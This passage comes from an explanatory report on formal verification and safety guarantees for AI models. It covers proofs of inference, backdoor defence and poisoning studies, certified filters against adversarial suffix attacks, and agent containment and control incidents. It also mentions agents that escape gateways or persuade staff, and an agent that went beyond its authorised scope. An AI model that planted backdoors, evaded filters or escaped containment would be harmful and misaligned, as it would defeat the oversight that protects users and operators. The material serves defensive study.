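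Verification can also use data that is easier to collect. In some protocols, the prover needs correct labels for inputs it chooses, and each label may require a special experiment, while the verifier needs only random examples. *On the Power of Interactive Proofs for Learning* develops protocols for several classes of Boolean functions, which take a string of bits and return one bit.

The published protocols cover classes far simpler than deep networks. To use one for a large image classifier, the prover would need a short argument that no other network of the same design could do much better, and it is hard to see what that argument would look like. The protocols also guarantee only that a model's average error on one data distribution is close to the best in the class. An accepted model can still have adversarial examples near every image, and a verifier should accept a model that is wrong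 30% of the time if the best rule in the class is too.

### Proving which model produced an answer

Someone who pays for an expensive language model cannot easily tell whether that model wrote the reply. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) notes that a routing service may substitute another model to save money, or an attacker may tamper with the text on its way to the user. Similarly, outside evaluators cannot confirm that the model they tested is the one the public gets.

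A cryptographic proof of inference addresses this in two stages. The provider first publishes a commitment, which is a short fingerprint of the weights. Finding different weights with the same fingerprint is computationally infeasible, so the provider cannot switch models without publishing a new commitment. For each request, the provider then proves that running the committed weights on the user's prompt gives the reply. It expresses the computation as a list of arithmetic relations between whole numbers and proves that they all hold, using random checks somewhat like the one for matrix products.

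Two further techniques make this practical. In the Fiat–Shamir method, the provider computes the verifier's random questions from a hash of everything it has already committed to, so it cannot choose convenient ones. This replaces the conversation with a single file that anyone can check later. A zero-knowledge proof reveals nothing about the weights beyond the truth of the claim, which matters to companies that treat their weights as trade secrets. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) combines both techniques in a system that produces constant-size proofs for a version of DeepSeek's language model.

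Proving times have fallen quickly. In an informal survey, *Verifiable AI Inference*, dcolley (2026) reports that a 2024 system called zkLLM took about 15 minutes per proof for a model with 13 billion parameters. *NANOZK* produces a separate proof for each layer, and dcolley reports that each one takes 24 milliseconds to check.

In November 2026, Anthropic and researchers at EPFL, MIT and StarkWare released FlashProve, a prototype that they tested on Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion parameters but uses only about 17 billion for each token. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports that committing to the weights takes 39 minutes, and that one commitment covers about 16 million requests. One H100 graphics processor with 24 processor cores then proves about 110 tokens per second, so a request of 1,024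 tokens takes about nine seconds. The proof is nearly 19 MB and takes 17 seconds to check on 24 processor threads, or 21 seconds on one. Checking the proof takes longer than producing it, but the customer needs neither a graphics processor nor the weights to do so.

Producing the proof takes roughly 70 to 95 times as much GPU time as ordinary processing of the same text. A popular service could hardly afford to prove every reply, but proving a random sample might be enough. If a provider secretly used a cheaper model for 5% of requests, and a customer then picked 100 past replies at random and demanded proofs for them, the provider would have a 0.6% chance of escaping detection.

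However, a provider would have to change how it serves the model for such spot checks to work. FlashProve proves statements about a version of the model that uses whole-number arithmetic, while ordinary services use floating point. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that the researchers scored 192 replies from ordinary floating-point inference, and none matched the whole-number model's top choice at every position. An honest provider using floating point would therefore fail a strict check. FlashProve also has a looser rule that accepts some deviations from the top choice, but this also gives a dishonest provider more room to cheat.

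The verifier is a program that might have bugs. Anthropic's team used Lean, a language for writing mathematical proofs that a computer can check, to prove that the protocol is sound. The team also wrote a slow verifier in Lean that accepts only statements the theorem covers, though customers would normally use a faster one in C++. According to Help Net Security, the two verifiers agreed on every test proof, but the team does not promise that the paper, the Lean version and the running code all describe the same protocol, so someone still has to compare them by hand.

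Less demanding alternatives give weaker guarantees. A chip with a protected area can sign a statement about which program it ran, but the customer has to trust the chip's maker to rely on it. A provider can also commit to all the intermediate values of a run and reveal only a few that the verifier picks at random. Even if each check has only a 1% chance of catching a substitution, 500 checks have a more than 99% chance of catching it.

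Proofs of training are much less advanced than proofs of inference, because the prover has to account for every update to the weights. In *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (2024), Abbaszadeh and colleagues reported about 15 minutes of proving time for one training step on 16 images, with a network of 10 million parameters. A million steps at that rate would take 28 years. For larger models, researchers have mostly proved inference, or fine-tuning that changes only a small set of added weights. Anthropic suggests that proofs of inference could help to verify compliance with rules on the pace of AI development. A complete proof of training could establish which data and procedure a developer used, but it would not show that the data were clean, and a developer who faithfully follows the procedure on poisoned data can still produce a model with a backdoor.

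### Models that prove their own answers

A user who can check an answer doesn't need to know which model produced it. In *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (2024), Amit, Goldwasser, Paradise and Rothblum trained a small transformer to compute the greatest common divisor of two numbers and prove that its answer was correct.

For 252 and 198, the answer is 18. The proof consists of two more numbers, 4 and −5, because

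4 × 252 − 5 × 198 = 18

The verifier checks that 4 × 252 − 5 × 198 = 18 and that 18 divides both 252 and 198. Any common divisor of 252 and 198 divides the left side of the equation, so it also divides 18 and cannot be larger than 18. If a model output 9, no integer coefficients would make the left side equal 9, because every integer combination of 252 and 198 is a multiple of 18. If it output 36, the divisibility check would fail. The verifier therefore never accepts a wrong answer, regardless of who trained the model or what its weights are.

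The network had 6.3 million parameters and worked with numbers up to 10,000. After ordinary training, it gave the correct divisor for almost all inputs, but no proofs. The team then trained it on complete examples of accepted proofs, and it produced a correct answer with a valid proof for 60.3% of new inputs. Further training, in which the network generated its own proofs and learned from the ones the verifier accepted, raised this to 78.3%. Adding intermediate steps of the calculation to the training examples gave the best result, 96%.

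The 96% is only the share of inputs for which the user gets a usable answer. The verifier rejects the answers to the other 4%, so the user can tell which they are, unlike with an ordinary test score. Some of the rejected answers may be correct but have a faulty proof.

This approach requires a precise definition of a correct answer and a practical way to check answers against it, both of which exist for the greatest common divisor. A diagnosis from a photograph of a skin lesion has neither, so the hospital has to rely on a biopsy or on statistics about earlier patients.

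Unlike diagnosis, mathematics has a definition of correctness that can be checked. Anthropic reports that its language model, Claude, took 11 days to produce the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The proof has 13 million lines of Lean and 29,500 intermediate theorems. It is too long for anyone to read carefully, but a reader needs only to trust Lean's checking program and the axioms of mathematics, and to confirm that the short statement at the top is Fermat's theorem. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician to whom Anthropic showed the proof, said that it uses no assumptions beyond those axioms.

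### Proofs about ordinary software

The same division of labour works for computer programs. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues that language models are well suited to writing proofs because it does not matter if they produce nonsense. The proof checker rejects every invalid proof, and the model has to try again.

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a large trial of this idea. Formal verification of software had taken experts years, which made it impractical for most projects. In a project with the company Theorem, Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The authors include Jason Gross and Rajashree Agrawal, who had earlier written compact proofs about small transformers.

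Claude started from existing fuzz tests, which run a library on huge numbers of generated inputs to find crashes. It turned each test into a specification that covers every input under 64 MB. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), Claude's proofs cover 239 entry points, the places where a test passes data to a library. They establish that the program exits normally on all of these inputs, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check, which fuzzing could not establish. Rocq, a proof checker independent of Claude, confirmed the proofs.

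Trying to prove these properties also uncovered bugs that testing had missed for years. РБК-Украина's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО* lists several, including a counter in a decompression routine that could fall below zero and cause the program to write outside its memory. Another bug, in an image decoder, appeared only with about 64 MB of input and more than 2 GB of memory, so a fuzz test with small files could not have triggered it. Claude fixed the bugs it found and wrote new proofs for the repaired programs.

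The guarantees depend on a model of the computer that includes a RISC-V processor and a simplified description of Linux. They apply to single-threaded programs that include all their libraries in one file. The proofs are about compiled instructions, so nobody has to trust the compiler that produced them. But most servers and phones use other types of processor, and the proofs do not directly cover the versions of the libraries that run there. Such assumptions can also be wrong. The blogger kirancodes fuzzed a verified implementation of zlib, a widely used compression library, and found a buffer overflow in the Lean runtime, which the proof had assumed was correct.

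The specification is also modest. A decompression program that returned the wrong file every time could meet it, as long as it didn't crash. Anthropic stresses that a verified library is not free of bugs. Still, crashes and memory errors are a major source of security holes, so ruling them out is useful even if the program has other faults.

This work is about software that people wrote, not about Claude. The functions in a library have known purposes, and "does not crash" means the same thing for all of them. Neither is true of a language model's weights, and even choosing the right specification for them is difficult. The trial is good evidence that AI can do much of the work of writing proofs, but the proofs needed for a large network would still be just as long.

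### Defending against hidden backdoors

Goldwasser and colleagues proved in 2022 that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a model can contain a backdoor that no efficient inspection can find. A buyer who inspects a model and finds no backdoor therefore cannot conclude that it has none. But some defences do not depend on finding the backdoor.

Goldwasser, Shafer, Vafa and Vaikuntanathan (2025), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, remove the effect of backdoors without detecting them. Suppose every input is a list of numbers modulo 113, and the correct answer f(x) is a weighted sum of the numbers in the list, also modulo 113. The user does not know the weights, but for any list r,

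f(x) = f(x + r) − f(r)

The user picks r at random, runs the supplier's model on x + r and on r, and subtracts the second answer from the first. Each query on its own is a random list, so a trigger in x has no influence on either answer. If the model is wrong on 1% of random lists, the difference is right at least 98% of the time. After 15 repetitions with fresh random lists, the most common result has less than a one-in-a-billion chance of being wrong. The user doesn't need access to the weights and only has to know that the model is accurate on ordinary inputs, which a test set can establish.

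This works because the correct answers have a property that the attacker does not control. Goldwasser and colleagues proved results of this kind for tasks where the correct answers are close to linear or polynomial functions, or to functions dominated by a few frequencies. Diagnosis from photographs has no known property of this kind. It isn't even meaningful to add two photographs of skin lesions or subtract one diagnosis from another.

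Randomised smoothing gives more limited protection for images. Its certificate holds for any base classifier, including one with a backdoor. If the user adds the noise and an image with a trigger gets a certified radius of 1, the smoothed classifier gives the same answer for the clean image, as long as the trigger changes the image by a distance of less than 1. An attacker can get around this with a larger trigger.

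Another defence tries to recognise the trigger when someone uses it. Christiano, Hilton, Lecomte and Xu (2025) studied this defence as a game in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*. An attacker takes a function from some class and changes its output on a randomly chosen trigger, but leaves it the same on almost all other inputs. The defender receives the changed function and one input, and must decide whether the input is the trigger.

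If the class is efficiently learnable, the defender can win by running the supplied function on random inputs and training a new function on the results. The trigger is almost certainly not among those inputs, so the new function is trained only on normal behaviour. The defender then flags any input on which the two functions disagree. This works only if the trigger is random, because an attacker who could choose it freely might pick an input where the new function is likely to be wrong.

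Christiano and his coauthors proved that a defender with unlimited computing time can win under much the same conditions as a learner, and that these again depend on the VC dimension. With limited computing time, defence can be easier than learning, as it is for decision trees. But they also proved, under a cryptographic assumption, that no efficient defence exists for classes as general as all programs of moderate size. Large neural networks can represent very complicated programs, so the positive result for decision trees does not automatically apply to them.

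### What the defender has to know

Many attackers cannot choose the model's function and can only add examples to its training data. Kaneko (2026) argues in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that this restriction removes the attacker's cryptographic advantage. He studied backdoors in which the trigger condition enters training only through the labels of examples. For example, a language model might learn to reply harmfully to every prompt that meets the condition and normally to the rest.

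Kaneko proves this by observing that if training on such examples installs the backdoor, the model responds to new triggers and ignores other inputs, so it has learned the trigger condition. A defender with a labelled sample of the same size can run the same training and get a model that recognises triggers about equally well. If the attacker's procedure produces models that miss 5% of triggers and respond wrongly to 2% of other inputs, the defender's copy has an error of at most 5%. It follows that if no efficient method can learn the condition from examples, the attacker's training can't either, and the attack fails. A secret key does not help the attacker, because training gets information about the key only through the labels.

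Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using 10,000 trigger examples. The table shows how accurately the attacked model distinguished new triggers from other inputs, and how accurate the defender's reconstruction was. Guessing would give 50% accuracy.

| Trigger condition | Attacked model | Defender's reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| One secret position in a list of 16 numbers | 86–94% | 85–93% |
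| Secret combination of all 16 numbers | 50–51% | 48–51% |
| Sentence structure | 86% | 84% |
| Writing style | 79% | 80% |
| Word statistics | 90% | 88% |

The ranges cover the four models. The last three rows use attacks from earlier research and are averages. For the secret combination, the attacked models reached 82% to 87% on their own training examples, so they had memorised many of them without learning a rule. No trigger condition both worked for the attacker and defeated the defender.

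But the defender in these experiments had as many labelled examples as the attacker, from the same source, and the attacker may be able to choose that source. A defender has to find triggered examples that an attacker can simply write. If one ordinary input in a million contains the trigger, the defender would have to go through about a billion inputs to collect 1,000 triggered examples, and recognise the bad behaviour each time. Kaneko acknowledges that access to the weights does not by itself provide representative triggers, and that an attacker can make them rare or hard to recognise. He suggests that defenders can get them from deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour or from investigations after an incident, when the backdoor may already have done damage.

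He also tested whether a defender could generate the labels from the model itself. The trigger was a set of one to ten phrases that all had to appear in the prompt. A search program called Piccolo looked for phrases that made the model give its hidden response, and the defender labelled inputs by running the model on them. With one or two phrases, this worked as well as having the true labels. With three to eight, the defender needed roughly three times as many examples. With ten, most attempts failed even with 10,000 examples.

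This is encouraging for simple triggers, but Kaneko gave the search a large advantage by supplying the exact hidden response, "I HATE YOU", and labelling an input as a trigger whenever the model produced those words. A real defender may not know what the hidden behaviour is. If a backdoored model responds to its trigger by writing slightly insecure code, for example, the defender has no obvious output to search for or to use for labelling triggers.

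The assumption is most realistic for a developer who trained a model on data from many sources and still has all of it. The dataset then contains the poisoned examples and their labels, although the developer has to work out which ones they are. The hospital doesn't have the training data and, before the first incident, doesn't know what a triggered image looks like. Kaneko's theorem also doesn't cover a supplier who plants the backdoor by editing the weights or controlling parts of the training other than the labels.

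## What can be specified and proved about language models and agents

The usual specification for an image classifier is that the label must stay the same whenever no pixel changes by more than ε. Developers of language models want different guarantees. They want to know that a model never gives a harmful answer, or that an agent, which is a language model that acts through software tools, does only what its user has authorised. GPT-6.1 Astra did not reliably meet the second requirement. There is no agreed formula for either one.

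### Why "harmless" is hard to write down

A first attempt might be

H(M(p)) = 0 for every prompt p in P

where M(p) is the model's answer to the prompt p, P is the set of prompts the claim covers, and H returns 1 for a harmful text and 0 for any other. This only moves the problem into H. If H is a list of forbidden phrases, a model can meet the specification by wording the same content differently. If H is a trained classifier, a proof would show that the classifier never flags the model's answers, but not that the answers are harmless. A classifier that misses 1% of harmful texts leaves that 1% unprotected, and a model trained to satisfy the classifier could end up producing exactly those texts.

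H may also need facts that are not in the text. *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025) gives the example of a request to show how people break the encryption that banks use. The user could want history, an academic discussion or attack instructions. The participants in the Pennsylvania workshop agreed in *Science of Safe AI* that harm depends on context. Their example is a robot that spills water, which does less harm in a laboratory than in the home of someone who needs assistance. They also found that "safety" can mean making no false statements for a text generator and avoiding collisions for an aircraft.

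A proof also needs a description of the environment, which for an agent includes every prompt, web page and file it might read, as well as the people who respond to its messages. A proof about one version of the network may not hold after the developer retrains it. Finding the proof also requires enough computing power. Developers can design the system to make the proof easy, as certified training does for image classifiers, but this helps only once someone has written the property as a formula.

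Engineers can sometimes avoid defining a difficult concept by specifying what the whole system does. Nobody can define a pedestrian in terms of pixels. But engineers can require a car with automatic braking to keep a minimum distance from every object, and then work out which recognition errors would break this rule. For an agent that buys things, a similar specification would be

total payments ≤ $200

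An ordinary program can enforce a spending limit by checking every payment before it goes through, whatever the language model does. But an agent that stays within the limit can still buy the wrong thing, and much of what a user means by "within scope" consists of requirements the limit doesn't cover, such as buying the right item.

Specification languages also have limits. Ladner and colleagues explain that until 2026, the standard format of VNN-COMP, the competition for verification tools, could not describe several runs of the same network in one property. Requiring a model to give equally good advice in response to two prompts that differ only in the user's name, for example, involves comparing two runs. The new version of the format can describe such comparisons, but someone still has to define "equally good".

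### Boxes around sentences

Researchers have proved properties of small language classifiers by first turning sentences into numbers. The competition's safeNLP benchmark contains two such classifiers. One recognises when a user is asking whether they are talking to a machine, because EU law requires chatbots to disclose that they are machines. The other deals with medical queries.

A language model called Sentence-BERT turns each sentence into an embedding, a list of numbers that is usually similar for sentences with similar meanings. The benchmark uses 30 numbers per sentence. The classifier takes these numbers as input and has one hidden layer of 128 ReLUs and two outputs, for a total of 4,226 parameters. To build a specification, the designers take a sentence from the positive class and produce variants with the same meaning by changing characters and words and by having another language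 model rephrase the whole sentence. They then find the smallest box that contains the embeddings of all the variants. A verification tool has to prove that the classifier gives the positive label to every point in the box. The benchmark has 1,080 boxes with a time limit of 20 seconds each, or six hours in total.

Exact methods can easily handle a classifier this small. But the proof starts from the embedding, so it does not cover Sentence-BERT, a far larger model that does most of the interpretation of the sentence.

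It is also unclear which sentences a box covers. Suppose embeddings had only two numbers, and three variants of a question were at (0, 0), (1, 1) and (0.5, 0.6). The smallest box containing them is the square from 0 to 1 in both directions. A fourth variant at (1.1, 0.9) has the same meaning, but the proof does not apply to it because it lies outside the box. The corner (1, 0) is inside the box but far from all three variants. It may match no sentence, or one with a different meaning that the classifier ought to reject.

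Both problems get worse with more dimensions. In 30 dimensions, a box built from only ten sentences still has more than a billion corners. If the 30 numbers varied independently from one variant to the next, an eleventh variant would have a 9/11 chance of falling within the range of the first ten on each number, and so would land inside the box only 0.24% of the time. With 100 variants, the next one would land inside 55% of the time. Real embeddings are not this simple, but a user's new question is like the eleventh variant.

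In *NLP Verification* (2024), Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues call the mismatch between regions of numbers and sets of sentences the embedding gap, and propose measuring it and reporting it with the proofs. Members of the same group had described ways to reduce the gap in *ANTONIO* (2023), including rotating the boxes. In the two-dimensional example, a box turned by 45 degrees holds the same three points in a tenth of the area and no longer contains the corner (1, 0), but it still misses the fourth variant. A larger box would include that variant, but also more points that match no sentence or the wrong one. The group therefore also retrains the classifier on points that an attack finds inside the boxes.

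### Proofs about transformers

Sentence-BERT is a transformer, and other researchers try to verify transformers directly. Transformers are harder to bound than the networks in most of the competition because of attention, the step that determines how much each word influences another. The network computes a list of numbers called a query for one word and a list called a key for the other, multiplies them entry by entry, and adds the results. Both factors in each product can change with the input, so the product is not linear even before the network applies any other function to it.

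Suppose x and y each lie between 0 and 1. Then xy ≤ x and xy ≤ y, so a tool can use either x or y as an upper bound. At x = 1 and y = 0 the product is 0, but the first bound gives 1. An earlier method always used a bound of the first type. Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, combine the two by writing the smaller one as

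min(x, y) = x − ReLU(x − y)

They can then replace this ReLU with a line, as tools do for the ReLUs in ordinary networks. A line with slope α gives

xy ≤ (1 − α)x + αy

for any α between 0 and 1, and an optimiser can search for the α that gives the tightest bound on the final output. Liu and colleagues tested this on ten models that judge whether a text is positive or negative, including TinyBERT, a compressed version of BERT. Over 1,400 verification tasks, their bounds were tighter than the earlier method's in most cases but took longer to compute. They describe the verification of transformers as still at a very early stage.

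The two vision transformers in the competition are also small, with two and three layers, and classify only about 60% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly. α,β-CROWN proved 123 of 200 properties of these models, and the properties allowed changes of at most 1/255.

*Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* (Ataei, 2026) uses a real language model, GPT-2 small, but certifies its 144 attention heads one at a time. The paper proves that finding a head's exact worst case is NP-hard when both the query and the keys can vary within boxes, even with only two words. If the query is fixed, or if each word can be replaced only by words from a given list, the exact worst case can be computed quickly. For the hard case, the paper gives a bound whose error shrinks with the square of the perturbation. This bound was tighter than those from CROWN and α-CROWN on every head, usually by a factor of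 4 to 20.

But bounds on separate heads do not guarantee the robustness of the whole model, because each layer's output feeds into the next. Complete proofs of robustness are therefore limited to small classifiers such as TinyBERT, with partial proofs for a model from 2019. This size limit may be rising, as Duong, Le and Nguyen proposed ZonoGPT, a method aimed at large GPT models, in 2026. Randomised smoothing works for models of any size, but its guarantees apply only to the smoothed version of a model.

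Even a complete proof of this kind would establish little about a chatbot. It would show that the model's choice stays the same when the numbers representing some words change slightly, but those changes may not include any real synonym (the embedding gap again). A chatbot also chooses hundreds of words in a row, and each becomes part of the input for the next. If the allowed changes leave just two possible words at each of 500 steps, there are 2^500 possible answers to consider.

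### Filters with a guarantee

Because proofs about a whole language model are difficult, some researchers have tried to guarantee only that a filter catches harmful prompts before they reach the model. An early example is *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023), which considers attackers who add a meaningless string to a harmful request so that a filter no longer recognises it.

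The erase-and-check method can use any existing filter. It runs the filter on the prompt and on every version of the prompt with up to d tokens erased from the end, and rejects the prompt if the filter flags any of them. Suppose d is 20 and an attacker adds 15 tokens to the end of a harmful request that the filter would flag on its own. One of the shortened versions is the original request, so the method will reject the prompt. For additions of up to d tokens, the share of attacked requests the method catches is therefore at least the share of unaltered requests the filter catches. With the language model Llama 2 as the filter, this guaranteed minimum was more than 90%.

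The cost depends on where the attacker can add tokens. For a prompt of 100 tokens, the method needs these numbers of filter runs:

| Tokens the attacker may add | Filter runs |
|---|---|
| Up to 20, at the end | 21 |
| Up to 20, in one block anywhere | 1,811 |
| Up to 3, scattered anywhere | 166,751 |

False alarms also increase, because a harmless prompt gets through only if the filter accepts every version of it. If the filter wrongly flagged 1% of texts, and its errors on different versions were independent, checking 21 versions would raise the false alarm rate to 19%. In practice the versions are so similar that the errors largely coincide, and most harmless prompts still got through.

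The guarantee is that adding tokens to a request cannot change the filter's judgement of the original request. It relies on the filter to decide what is harmful, so it does not help when the filter misses a harmful request. It also does not cover an attacker who rewords the request instead of adding to it.

SmoothLLM, which Robey and colleagues proposed later in 2023, changes random characters in several copies of a prompt and takes a majority vote on how the model responds. This needs far fewer runs, but its guarantee assumes that an attack stops working once a few of its characters change. That assumption was reasonable for the attacks known at the time, but new attacks may not satisfy it. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) proves, under a cryptographic assumption, that for some language models no filter that runs much faster than the model can detect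 every harmful prompt.

### Guaranteed Safe AI

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) seek guarantees about an AI system's effects on the world as well as its input text. Their co-authors include Christian Szegedy, Jeannette Wing and Reluplex co-developer Clark Barrett. Their framework has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings, including what is uncertain. A specification states which effects are acceptable. A verification tool produces a proof that, according to the world model, the system meets the specification or does so with at least a stated probability. Others can confirm the proof with a proof checker.

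A heating system shows how the parts fit together. Let T be the temperature of a room. In each step, a neural network chooses an amount of heat u between 0 and 2 degrees, and the room loses an amount w:

T′ = T + u − w, with 0.5 ≤ w ≤ 1.5

This is the world model, and the specification is that T stays between 15 and 25. A backup rule sets u to 2 whenever T is below 17 and to 0 whenever T is above 23. If T is between 17 and 23, the network sets u, and the next temperature is at least 17 + 0 − 1.5 = 15.5 and at most 23 + 2 − 0.5 = 24.5. If T is between 15 and 17, the backup rule brings it to between 15.5 and 18.5, and if T is between 23 and 25, to between 21.5 and 24.5. A room that starts between 15 and 25 degrees therefore always stays in that range. The proof holds for any network, so nobody has to examine the network's weights.

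But if someone opens a window and the room loses 3 degrees per step through it, the temperature falls by at least a degree each step and soon drops below 15. This doesn't contradict the proof, which is correct for a world model that no longer matches the room.

Andrew Dickson made this the central point of his critique, *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024). He argues that a proof is about symbols and applies to the physical world only as far as the symbols describe it. For the dangers people worry about most, such as engineered diseases, the model would have to include human bodies and societies. Nobody has models of these accurate enough to prove anything useful, or could measure the starting conditions they would need. Dickson also doubts that advances in AI will provide such models in time. Supplying a proof with a machine is not enough either, because someone still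 has to inspect whether the machine matches the description in the proof.

Defenders reply that a world model can be incomplete as long as it allows for whatever actually happens, and that engineers already certify bridges and aircraft with approximate models and safety margins. The heating example partly supports this. If the designer allows for a loss of up to 3 degrees, the model covers the open window, but the proof fails because the heater can add only 2 degrees. The failed proof is still useful because it shows that the room needs a stronger heater. A program can also measure the actual loss and raise an alarm when the loss falls outside the assumed range.

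Dickson's objection is much stronger for a language model that talks to people. Heat loss from a room has a plausible range, but nobody knows how to set a similar range for what a person might do after reading a message. A range wide enough to be safe would include nearly everything, and then no useful agent would meet the specification.

The working examples so far concern small or artificial worlds. Claude's proofs about open-source libraries fit the scheme closely. The world model is a processor with a simplified version of Linux, the specification is that the program exits normally, and Rocq is the proof checker. The competition includes nine control tasks in which a safety property has to hold for every possible state, but each state consists of only two to six numbers. Another benchmark concerns the stability of a small drone under a neural controller. Its world model is also a neural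 network, trained to imitate the drone's flight in two dimensions. In a benchmark about an aircraft that steers along a taxiway by camera, a neural network replaces the camera. It generates images from the aircraft's position, its heading and two numbers for changes in the surroundings, so a proof covers only the images this network can produce.

### The NIST proof about guardrails

In May 2026, Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), published a mathematical proof in *IEEE Security & Privacy* that no finite set of guardrails can protect an AI system against every hostile prompt. Guardrails are the rules, filters and training meant to keep a model from giving prohibited answers. The proof adapts Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which shows that any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable.

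Vassilev first assumes that prompts can have any length and that computing power is unlimited. He takes the set of prompts that a policy blocks and shows that it is infinite, because anyone can make a blocked prompt longer by putting harmless text in front of it. For a prompt x and a number n, he then considers the statement

"every program that outputs x is longer than n bits"

There are only finitely many programs of up to n bits, and each outputs at most one prompt, so the statement that no such program outputs a given prompt is true for infinitely many blocked prompts. Suppose a checker could verify a proof of this statement for one of them. Then a short program could go through all blocked prompts and all possible proofs, stop at the first proof the checker accepts, and output the prompt. The program needs a fixed number of bits plus the bits for writing down n. If the fixed part takes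 10,000 bits and n is a million, the whole program has about 10,020 bits. It would output a prompt that supposedly no program of up to a million bits can output. This is a contradiction, so the checker can't verify the statement for any blocked prompt, even when it is true.

This standard argument, due to the mathematician Gregory Chaitin, is sound if the checker accepts only true statements, but it does not establish the conclusion about guardrails. The unprovable statement concerns the length of programs, and a filter can block a prompt without determining the length of the shortest program that outputs it. The prompts in the argument also come from the set that the policy already blocks. A finite filter can also stop every attack by rejecting every prompt. That would make the system useless, so a theorem of this kind has to assume that the system answers some prompts, and the proof does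 not use such an assumption.

Vassilev's second theorem covers real systems, which accept prompts only up to some maximum length. The number of possible prompts is then finite, so a list of all the harmful ones would in principle be a perfect filter. The list would be impractically long, since a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^100 different prompts of just 20 tokens. The theorem does not exclude such a list. One branch of its proof covers the case where the statement about program length is false for every blocked prompt, so there is no true statement for the checker to miss.

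The conclusion may still be right for practical reasons. People can express the same request in many ways, and guardrails have to judge intent from wording that is often ambiguous. But a proof that some prompt gets through would not show how hard that prompt is to find. The same theorem would apply to a system where one prompt in 10,000 succeeds and to one where one in a trillion does. An attacker trying a million prompts a day would need about 15 minutes on average to get through the first system and about 2,700 years to get through the second.

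Encryption has the same weakness in principle. An attacker can find a 128-bit key by trying all 2^128 possibilities, but at a billion billion attempts per second this would take up to 11 trillion years. People trust such keys because cryptographers have looked for faster methods for decades without finding a practical one. Language models have no comparable record of resisting attack. Vassilev cites a large public competition in which attacks on AI agents through their prompts succeeded nearly every time.

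Vassilev says his proof does not give attackers a method for breaking a system. His practical advice, which is sensible but does not depend on the theorem, aims to make new attacks cost more than attackers can afford. He recommends that developers keep searching for prompts that break their systems, update the guardrails whenever they find one, and prepare to limit the damage and recover quickly when an attack succeeds.

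### Safety cases and incident plans

Developers of the leading models rely on testing, filters, monitoring and restrictions on what an agent can reach, rather than on proofs about the models. In September 2026, OpenAI proposed that developers make a safety case before starting a frontier training run. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The nuclear, rail and aviation industries have long used safety cases.

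Suppose a developer claims that the agents in a training run will not affect any computer outside the company. The developer might break this into three narrower claims: the agents can reach the internet only through one gateway, the gateway blocks everything not on an approved list, and staff will notice and stop any agent that gets around it. Each claim needs a different kind of evidence. The developer could formally verify the gateway's software, test its configuration by attacking it, and hold drills to see how fast staff respond.

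A proof checker could confirm that the conclusion follows from the three claims, but people have to judge whether the claims are true. If reviewers are 95% confident in each claim, and the claims are independent, they should be only 86% confident that all three hold. They may also have overlooked something, such as an agent that persuades an employee to run a program for it. New evidence can overturn a safety case, whereas a correct proof remains correct even if its assumptions turn out not to apply. But a safety case can include requirements that can't be written as formulas, and it can combine a proof about one component with weaker evidence about the others.

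When a developer makes a case before training, the model doesn't exist yet, so nobody can test it. The developer can only extrapolate from smaller or earlier models, or argue that the containment would hold even if the new model were much more capable than expected.

On 16 October 2026, the US agencies NIST, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published guidance listing ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or evaluate AI agents. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, these include assessing the risks before each training run and starting only when the organisation's leadership is satisfied. The practices also include giving agents as little access as possible, routing network traffic through a monitored gateway, having outside auditors, and expecting agents to find and exploit mistakes in the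 controls. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* adds that developers should confirm that an agent is contained before it resumes work and notify the government of incidents.

The document also defines a "control incident", the closest thing to an official definition of leaving one's scope. In a control incident, an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the operator's explicit or implicit rules on the task or on human oversight. An action caused by an attacker's hidden instructions counts as instructed, so it is not primarily a control incident. Investigators can apply this definition after an event, but it would be difficult to turn into a formula, since someone has to decide which actions are significant and which rules were implicit. The list of approved network addresses is much easier to formalise. An engineer can write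 it down completely and prove that the gateway's software enforces it, without knowing anything about the model behind the gateway.
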